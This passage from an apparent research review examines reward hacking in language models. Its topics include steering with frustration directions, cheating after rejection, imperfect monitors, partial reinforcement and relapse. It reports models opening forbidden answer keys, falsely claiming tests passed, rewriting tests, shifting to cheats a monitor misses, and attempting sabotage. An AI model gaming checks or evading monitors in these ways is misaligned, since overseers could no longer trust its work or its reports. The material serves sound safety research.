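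Larger doses did affect what Qwen understood. At −0.5 it never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even straight after a message saying that the test had failed. In runs without cheating, Qwen pointed out the contradictory tests in 99% of its replies to a rejection at −0.25, but in only 10% at −0.5. The direction therefore carries information about failure as well as something like distress. A model that believes it has passed has no reason to cheat, so a low cheating rate alone can't show which of the two the steering removed. On a solvable version of the task, Qwen succeeded in all 20 runs at −0.5, so an ordinary coding test would not have revealed the problem.

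Even the moderate steering doses were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a cheat. Adding 12.5% of the activation's length raised cheating from 41% to 75%. If the effect on the log-odds is proportional to the dose, the natural rise of 2.3 points would raise cheating from 41% to about 48%. This rough estimate is a modest effect, but it may understate the role of the natural state because the researchers steered only one layer of the network.

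Steering gave mixed results in other models. Adding task badness raised Gemma-4-31B's cheating rate on ImpossibleBench from 42% to 56%, and subtracting a larger amount lowered it to 20%, while a comparable random direction made no clear difference. On the business task, neither task badness nor desperation had a clear effect. That task's instructions never explicitly forbid opening the competitor's document, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues propose that task badness drives only cheating that the model recognises as cheating. This could be right, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the result.

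In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the task-badness direction cut use of the forbidden function from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase use. The study compared this with two random directions chosen in advance. One changed nothing, but the other cut cheating to 1 run in 146 by making the model write about three times as much and solve more problems honestly. By the study's own rule, the effect was therefore not specific to task badness.

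### Rejection and the forbidden answer key

A more natural way to produce a frustration-like state is to reject a model's answers, as Soligo and colleagues did with Gemma. Jhaveri and colleagues did the same with Gemma 3 27B, then measured whether the model broke rules afterwards. They used impossible puzzles, ordinary requests, and conversations in which another model dismissed Gemma's answers and kept changing its demands. Each conversation had a control with the same task and number of turns but no rejection, and both versions ended with the same unrelated question.

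On a scale of 0 to 10, Claude Sonnet 5 rated the frustration in Gemma's last reply before that question. After seven rejections on the puzzles, Gemma averaged 5.8, compared with 3.1 in the control. Four rejections of ordinary requests had a larger effect, raising the average from 0.3 to 4.6. Gemma's written frustration dropped to almost nothing when it turned to the unrelated question.

The measures all changed in the same direction, but by different amounts. Gemma's reported negative feelings rose most in the conversations with changing demands, while the frustration probe's reading barely changed on the puzzles, even though Gemma's writing there was highly frustrated. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that rejection produces several related states rather than one.

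The rule-breaking test used 72 new scenarios. Gemma received up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then had a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false statement, or quit. It misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% of the time after seven rejections. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. In one example, Gemma said it had "exhausted all logical approaches" and would now read the key.

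This is the clearest evidence that failure leads to cheating without any change to a model's activations. But a rejection is both more unpleasant and more informative than a neutral reply, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The increase was very specific, which also favours information as the explanation. A model that learns its answers are wrong has a particular reason to look up the right ones, whereas general distress might increase other kinds of misbehaviour as well.

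The probe results give some support to the idea that a frustration-like state leads to cheating. Among conversations with the same number of rejections, Gemma was more likely to misbehave if its frustration or desperation reading was higher just before it had the opportunity. An increase of one standard deviation in either reading raised the log-odds of misbehaviour by 0.27, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. The frustration score for its writing did not predict misbehaviour. The number of rejections can't explain the probe result, but a higher reading might reflect a puzzle that looked more hopeless.

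When Jhaveri and colleagues added the desperation direction, misbehaviour fell slightly, from 45% to 41%, and a random direction of the same size had about the same effect. If desperation caused the cheating, adding it should have increased the cheating. They consider this weak evidence because the steering was small. The probes predict rule-breaking in this model, but a causal role has not been demonstrated.

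### Retraining the response to rejection

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to change Gemma's response through further training. In the main version, they trained it on 6,000 of its own correct, calmly narrated solutions to school mathematics problems and on 1,500 examples of finding and fixing a planted error. This cut the increase in frustration under rejection by 1.8 points. Neutral narration had a similar effect, so the calm tone apparently didn't matter.

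For the shared-history test they had proposed, they gave the original and retrained models the same conversations, written by the original Gemma and containing seven rejections. The middle column shows how much misbehaviour changed after these conversations. The next column shows that change minus the change after neutral conversations, which leaves the part specific to rejection.

| Training | Change in misbehaviour (points) | Part specific to rejection (points) | Correcting errors |
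|---|---|---|---|
| Calm narration, with planted errors | −18.5 | −3.8 | Slightly better |
| Neutral narration, with planted errors | −16.3 | +2.0 | About the same |
| Calm narration only | −11.7 | +2.6 | Slightly worse |
| Joyful character | −29.2 | −12.5 | Worse |
| Documents presenting failure as normal | −39.1 | −18.7 | Much worse |

Every retrained model had lower frustration and desperation readings and misbehaved less, even though its input contained the same record of failure. A history of failure therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a model will cheat. But with the three kinds of narration, misbehaviour fell about as much after neutral conversations as after failure, which looks more like a general improvement in following rules than a calmer response to failure.

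Only training on a joyful character or on documents about failure clearly weakened the effect of rejection itself, and both damaged Gemma's ability to correct mistakes. After character training, it caught 24.5% of planted errors, down from 40.5%. Training on the documents, which described failed attempts as a normal part of long projects, made Gemma 23 percentage points less likely to repair a faulty step, and it wrongly flagged 21% of correct solutions, up from 10%. These models may have cheated less partly because they had become worse at judging whether something was wrong, much as Qwen stopped cheating when strong steering led it to read failed tests as passed.

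### Cheating again after the first time

If cheating relieves a pressure that builds up through failure, a model that has just cheated should be less likely to cheat again until it has failed more times. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with all earlier games still in their input. The models often took several games to find and use the hidden solution. Once they had cheated, they almost always cheated again in later games.

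The researchers call this behaviour addictive, but one would also expect it from a model that has learned where the answers are and that using them works. Copying may contribute, since Gumaan found that small models tend to repeat actions already in their input. Some runs may also have been more prone to cheating from the start. Roth and colleagues did not measure the models' internal states, so they can't say whether anything like pressure fell after the first cheat, but if it did, the models still did not return to honest play.

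## Does intermittent reward make unwanted model behaviour harder to remove?

When a developer catches only some of a model's cheating, the rest is still rewarded, which amounts to a partial reinforcement schedule. If models showed the partial reinforcement extinction effect seen in animals, cheating that was caught half the time could become harder to remove than cheating that was never caught, though reward training by itself gives no reason to expect this.

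No published study appears to have rewarded a behaviour at different rates in a language model and then measured how long it lasted once the reward stopped. Xiong and colleagues borrowed latent learning from animal psychology, but that is a different effect. The closest evidence comes from research on monitors (programs that flag suspected cheating during training) and from cases where developers withdrew or reversed a reward.

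### How much cheating a monitor has to catch

Suppose that a cheat earns 1 when the monitor misses it and $-c$ when the monitor catches it, which happens with probability $q$. Its average reward is

$$(1-q) - cq = 1 - q(1+c).$$

If honest work earns $s$ on average, cheating pays better until $q$ exceeds

$$\frac{1-s}{1+c}.$$

| Average reward for honest work ($s$) | Threshold if a caught cheat earns nothing ($c=0$) | Threshold if a caught cheat costs 1 ($c=1$) |
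|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Training responds to the difference between the expected rewards for cheating and for honest work, so cheating should spread when the monitor's catch rate is below the threshold and decline when it is above. With $s$ at 0.3 and no penalty, a monitor that catches 60% of cheats still leaves cheating rewarded 40% of the time, compared with 30% for honest work. On a task that no honest program can pass, a monitor without a penalty would have to catch every cheat to remove the advantage of cheating.

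Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached an equivalent condition for GRPO using $J$, the measure of a grader's accuracy given earlier. If we substitute honest attempts for good answers, $J$ is $s - (1-q)$, which is positive when $q$ is above $1-s$. In their analysis, the sign of $J$ determines which kind of answer takes over, and its size mostly affects how fast. When they added random scoring errors while training a small Qwen model to write Python, the model's accuracy rose if $J$ was positive and fell if it was negative. Gupta and Joshi caution that with limited training and a penalty for drifting from the original model, random errors can lower the final accuracy as well as delay it.

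By this reasoning, a cheat that is rewarded only occasionally should take hold more slowly than one that is rewarded every time, if it takes hold at all. This prediction is about how the habit forms, not how long it lasts once the reward stops, which is what the partial reinforcement extinction effect describes.

### Training with an imperfect monitor

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, gave Qwen3-4B programming problems with a loophole that let the model write its own version of the function that ran the tests. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned 0.5. An answer flagged by the monitor lost 3 points, so a caught hack earned the same 0.5 as honest code that compiled but failed the tests. Wong and colleagues call this a penalty, but it only cancels the reward for passing, so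 it corresponds to $c=0$ in the table.

Wong and colleagues made some of their monitors by taking the correct labels and flipping a random share of them. With 90% accuracy, a hack earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, where the last term is the penalty from false alarms, so honest work earns more. At 70% accuracy, hacking earns 1.4 and honest work 0.65, with missed hacks and false alarms contributing equally to the change. Consistent with this, they found less hacking with the more accurate of these monitors.

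An earlier benchmark, *Steering RL Training*, used the same loophole and also set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After training without a monitor, it hacked in 79%. The hacking rate stayed at about zero when the monitor never made a mistake, but averaged 15% when the monitor was 90% accurate.

That average comes from three runs, only one of which learned to hack, so it doesn't describe a typical run. The threshold may explain why the runs diverged. If honest work succeeds only 20% of the time, as it did at the start of Wong and colleagues' training runs, it earns 0.8 with a 90% accurate monitor, exactly as much as hacking. Small random differences early in training could then determine whether a run learns to hack. Partly for this reason, Wong and colleagues later used ten runs per condition.

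They also found that light or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop hacking. A half-sized penalty would leave a hack with 2 points even if the monitor caught it every time, more than the 1.55 for honest work at a 35% success rate, so we can't infer resistance to punishment from the hack's survival. When the penalty was double the usual size and rose with the monitor's suspicion, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers.

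Easier problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, all runs learned to hack on problems that the model initially solved 20% of the time. On problems that it initially solved 49% of the time, only 60% of runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later. The threshold can't fully explain this result, because an unmonitored hack always gets the full reward, which is more than an honest attempt gets on average at either level of difficulty. A more likely reason is that a rare hack gets a smaller advantage when many honest answers in its group pass. Another 400 steps of training on the easier problems made little difference.

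Sycophancy in the medical chat task was rewarded on something like a partial schedule from the start. Half of the patients suggested a correct diagnosis and half a wrong one. Agreeing earned 1 when the patient was right and 0.5 when the patient was wrong, so a model that always agreed would average 0.75. With better-designed monitors, sycophancy ended 22 to 23 percentage points lower than with no monitor, at about the same level as after training without the loophole. The inconsistent reward for agreement did not stop these monitors from working, but nobody compared it with consistent reward.

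### Random misses and blind spots

A rat on a random schedule can't tell which press will bring food, but a model may be able to learn which of its cheats a monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), using an arithmetic game introduced in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model has to reach a target number using each of the given numbers once, and it submits both a solution and a test of that solution. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule against using a number twice, or changing the problem.

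Ward and colleagues' monitor caught every fake test and nothing else. With a penalty for flagged answers, Qwen3-8B stopped submitting fake tests but learned to delete the rule, which it did in about 26% of its answers. The monitor missed these deletions, so anyone relying on it would have thought the cheating had ended.

This monitor detects only some of the cheating when all kinds are counted together. But fake tests never earned reward and deleting the rule always did, so the cheat that survived was on a continuous schedule. If it later proved hard to remove, the partial reinforcement extinction effect wouldn't be the reason. An experiment on schedules therefore needs a monitor that misses cheating at random, like the simulated monitors Wong and colleagues used.

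When Wong and colleagues used another language model as the monitor, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% in unmonitored runs to 29%, and the monitor was slightly more likely to miss hacks with such explanations. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a similar process in simulated regulations. When researchers added rules to close each loophole, models adapted to the new wording and often kept the same exploit.

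This also makes low reported rates of cheating hard to interpret. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that a grading agent cut the reward for confirmed reward hacking to zero, and that confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. That figure would not include any kind of cheating the grader didn't recognise.

### Removing a habit that has already formed

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing extinction because it started with models that already cheated in about a quarter of their answers. One experiment used the test-function loophole with Qwen3-4B and checked a third of the passing answers with a more reliable test. A caught cheat scored as far below an honest failure as a pass scored above it, which corresponds to $c=1$. Training then continued for 40 steps.

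| Which passing answers they checked | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| Individual answers chosen at random | 46–56% |
| All passing answers in randomly chosen groups | 36–52% |
| All passing answers in the groups with the fewest passes | Near zero |

Random checks failed even though every caught cheat carried a penalty. Two thirds of the cheats still earned their full reward, so the habit's persistence is not good evidence of the stubbornness seen in partially reinforced animals, though it may look similar. The average detection rate also hides differences between problems. With $c=1$, the threshold is close to 50% on a problem that the model almost never solves honestly, but only 10% on one that it solves honestly 80% of the time. Checking a third of passing answers is therefore more than enough on the easier problem but too little on the harder one.

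Li and colleagues attribute the third method's success to the size of the updates. As in the earlier calculation for GRPO, an answer that cheats without being caught is reinforced most strongly when few other answers in its group pass.

The penalty mattered as much as the choice of answers to check. When a caught cheat earned the same reward as an honest failure, checking the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than checking groups at random. In GRPO, if the only passing answers in a group are cheats, withholding their reward makes all the rewards in the group equal, so the update is zero. Scoring them below an honest failure makes the update discourage them.

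A penalty can reduce cheating even if a cheat still gets more reward than an honest failure, as long as honest work succeeds often enough. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model that was prone to cheating and cut the reward for each detected cheat from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Every penalty brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it further. In a separate run that began without examples of cheating, honest success reached about 78%, so honest work could eventually get more reward on average than a cheat rewarded at 0.75.

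In *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026), two small models could cheat by rewriting the tests for their programs. For about ten training steps they often tried this, but their programs failed the new tests. They then turned to honest solutions for about 15 steps. When those earned little reward, the models went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. The pattern appeared with five random seeds for both models.

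This resembles resurgence in animals, except that the early attempts at cheating had mostly earned nothing. To find out why the cheating returned, Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Cheating came back sooner when the limit was tighter. The limit changed what training reinforced without showing the model any additional failures, so reward explains the earlier return better than frustration does. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back to cheating.

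A useful behaviour can also decline when its reward is removed. Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, trained a voice assistant to look up information before the user had finished speaking. Before the final stage of reward training, it did this every time on one type of request. That stage rewarded correct answers but gave little or nothing for early lookups, and their rate fell to 21%. When Li and Shi retrained the assistant with a larger bonus for early lookups, the rate ended at 61%. The retraining was separate, so it isn't clear that any single model lost the behaviour and then recovered it. The fall also doesn't show that behaviour fades merely because its reward stops, since the assistant was still earning other rewards that may have favoured waiting.

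The effects of a reward might be easier to reverse before a habit forms. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained a model to answer questions about videos, then shuffled the frames to see whether its answers changed. The share of answers that stayed the same rose from roughly 0.76 to 0.91 between steps 16 and 24, which suggests that the model was increasingly answering without following the video. Xu then restarted training from points before and after this rise, cancelling the reward for correct answers that did not depend on frame order. After 50 steps, the share of unchanged answers reached 0.60 in the run restarted before the rise, but stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 in the run restarted after it.

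Much of that gap existed before the correction began. The score fell by roughly 0.16 in the early run and by at most about 0.13 in the late run, a smaller difference than the one between their final scores. In another run, which had the same correction from the start, the score rose to 0.89 and later fell to 0.67, so an established shortcut can decline given more time. The timing experiment, which used one model and one seed, shows that early correction leaves less to undo. It is weak evidence that an established shortcut becomes especially resistant to correction, and it did not vary how often the shortcut earned reward.

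A company may also discover a rewarded habit only after it has spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers with creature words over other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, however, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt, to which the reward did not apply.

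OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used these words even more than GPT-5.4 did. The episode therefore does not show how quickly the habit disappears without reward. It does suggest that a habit might persist through imitation after the reward is removed, because the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 included many with creature words.

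### Relapse after the behaviour seems to have gone

In animals, an extinguished behaviour can return after a delay or a change of surroundings. A model with fixed weights doesn't change while unused, so time alone should not bring a behaviour back, but a different kind of task or further training might.

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that resembles renewal. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as attempting sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made them behave well in chat-like tests, but they still misbehaved when working as agents. Broader safety training helped. The same dependence on context appeared in the simulated animal described earlier, whose neural network returned to an extinguished behaviour in its original surroundings.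 We don't know whether intermittent reward would have made the relapse worse in either case.

In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues taught models to follow a wrong hint in multiple-choice questions, trained them to stop, and then tested the effect of further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. They compared their own method, PEARL, with GRPO and with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. PEARL starts some attempts partway through a cheating answer and rewards the model for recovering. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-20B, which followed the hint 70.3% of the time after learning to cheat.

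| Method used to stop the cheating | Before unrelated training (%) | After unrelated training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| GRPO | 6.3 | 12.7 |
| PEARL | 1.7 | 3.8 |

These percentages cover only the questions that the model answered correctly without the hint, about 110 of the 200 in the test, so the rise after ordinary fine-tuning amounts to only about five questions. All of the later rates were also well below the 26.1% at which the model had followed hints before it was taught to cheat. Still, training unrelated to cheating brought some of the cheating back. Retraining on examples of cheating usually brought back more, and more examples had a larger effect.

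A model that rarely cheats at one stage can still have a tendency to cheat that later training brings out. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. The fine-tuned models hardly cheated at first, but reward training raised the rate above 80% in two of them. Those two models did not learn to cheat when they received reward training without the fine-tuning. In a further experiment with smaller models, the researchers kept the number of examples fixed and varied the share that contained cheating. Cheating started latest with the smallest share. This does not suggest that rare cheating leaves a stronger tendency than frequent cheating, but the models saw these examples as demonstrations and earned no reward for them.

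Ward and colleagues tried to avoid relapse by making the cheating removable. They added two sets of artificial neurons to the model, let flagged answers update only one set, and deleted that set after training. The model used fake tests in up to 38% of its answers before the deletion, and all kinds of cheating were close to zero afterwards. They have not tested whether a random schedule would spread the cheating into the neurons they keep.

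### An experiment that varies the schedule

To test for a partial reinforcement extinction effect in a language model, researchers could train three groups of models on the same programming loophole, rewarding the cheat with probability 1, 0.5 or 0.25. The unrewarded attempts would have to be random so that the models couldn't learn to predict them. Honest work would have to succeed less than a quarter of the time, because otherwise cheating would earn no more than honest work in the 0.25 group and the habit might never form. The researchers would then stop rewarding the cheat in all three groups and count the updates before it declined.

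The groups need to start the removal phase with the same habit. For a model with two options, if honest work earns $s$ and cheating earns nothing, the probability of cheating, $p$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -s\,[p(1-p)]^2,$$

multiplied by the step size. Past rewards do not appear in this equation, but the starting value of $p$ has a large effect. A model that cheats 99% of the time takes about eight times as long to fall to 50% as one that starts at 90%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces the ratio to a little over three. Two groups that both seem to cheat nearly all the time could therefore differ greatly in how long the habit lasts, whatever their schedules. It would be safer to stop each group's training when it reaches a middling level, such as 80%.

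Groups matched in this way will usually have earned different numbers of rewards, so a second comparison should match them on that number. The group rewarded least often would then need about four times as many cheats as the group that is always rewarded. In the simplest form of reward training, its cheating habit should end up no stronger than the other group's, and weaker if honest work sometimes succeeds, because unrewarded cheats also affect training. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards could narrow or reverse this difference because it magnifies rare rewards.

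During removal, half of the models in each group should still earn reward for honest work, and the other half should earn no reward at all. GRPO suits this experiment because its baseline doesn't depend on earlier rewards. A penalty for drifting from the original model would reduce cheating by itself, so researchers should leave it out or keep it the same in every group. After removal, they could train the models on unrelated material, as He and colleagues did, or briefly restore the reward for cheating and see how quickly it returns.

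With three schedules, two kinds of matching, two kinds of removal and ten seeds per combination, the experiment needs 120 runs. A 200-step run in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four processors. At that rate, the removal phase would take roughly 1,440 processor-hours.

Because a model never sees its reward in ordinary training, a test for frustration also needs a version in which the model sees whether each attempt succeeded and can try again within the same task. The two explanations then make these predictions:

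| Condition | Reward history alone | Frustration-like state |
|---|---|---|
| Results hidden, nothing earns reward | No average decline on any schedule | No separate effect, because the model sees no failure |
| Results hidden, honest work earns reward, same starting habit | Equal decline on every schedule | No separate effect |
| Results visible, same starting habit | Longer persistence after partial reward, if carrying on after failure used to pay | Longer persistence after partial reward, which weakens if steering reduces the state |
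| First visible failure after unbroken success | Extra effort only if training rewarded it | Largest rise in the state, followed by extra effort |

If partial reward made cheating persist longer even when the models couldn't see their results and started out cheating equally often, neither explanation would be enough. The weights would have to retain some effect of the old reward schedule that doesn't change how often the model cheats at first, perhaps a more general rule it learned from the unrewarded cheats.

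If the model can see its results, a difference in persistence between reward schedules would not establish frustration, because Amsel's and Capaldi's theories both predict one. To separate the two, researchers could subtract the desperation direction from the model's activations while leaving the failure messages in place. Persistence should fall if the model learned to continue in response to a frustration-like state, as in Amsel's theory, but hardly change if the messages alone prompt it to continue, as in Capaldi's.

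A parallel test with fixed weights would separate what a model learned in training from what it works out within a task. The researchers could make the cheat fail every time and count the attempts before each trained model stops or changes its approach. They could also replace the task partway through and check whether the model keeps taking the action that suited the old one. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) used the task-replacement measure in three simulated environments, and ordinary reward training increased this persistence in all of them.

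The reward schedule could also be given entirely in the prompt, with no special training. A model would read a record in which an action had worked every time, half the time or a quarter of the time, and then failed repeatedly. Each record should contain the same number of successes, because models tend to copy actions that appear often in their input. By the earlier calculation with a 1% cut-off, a model that stopped after about 1, 7 and 17 failures respectively could simply have inferred that the action no longer worked as before. A frustration-like state would help explain when the model stopped only if raising or lowering that state changed the stopping point while the model's estimate of the chance of success stayed the same.
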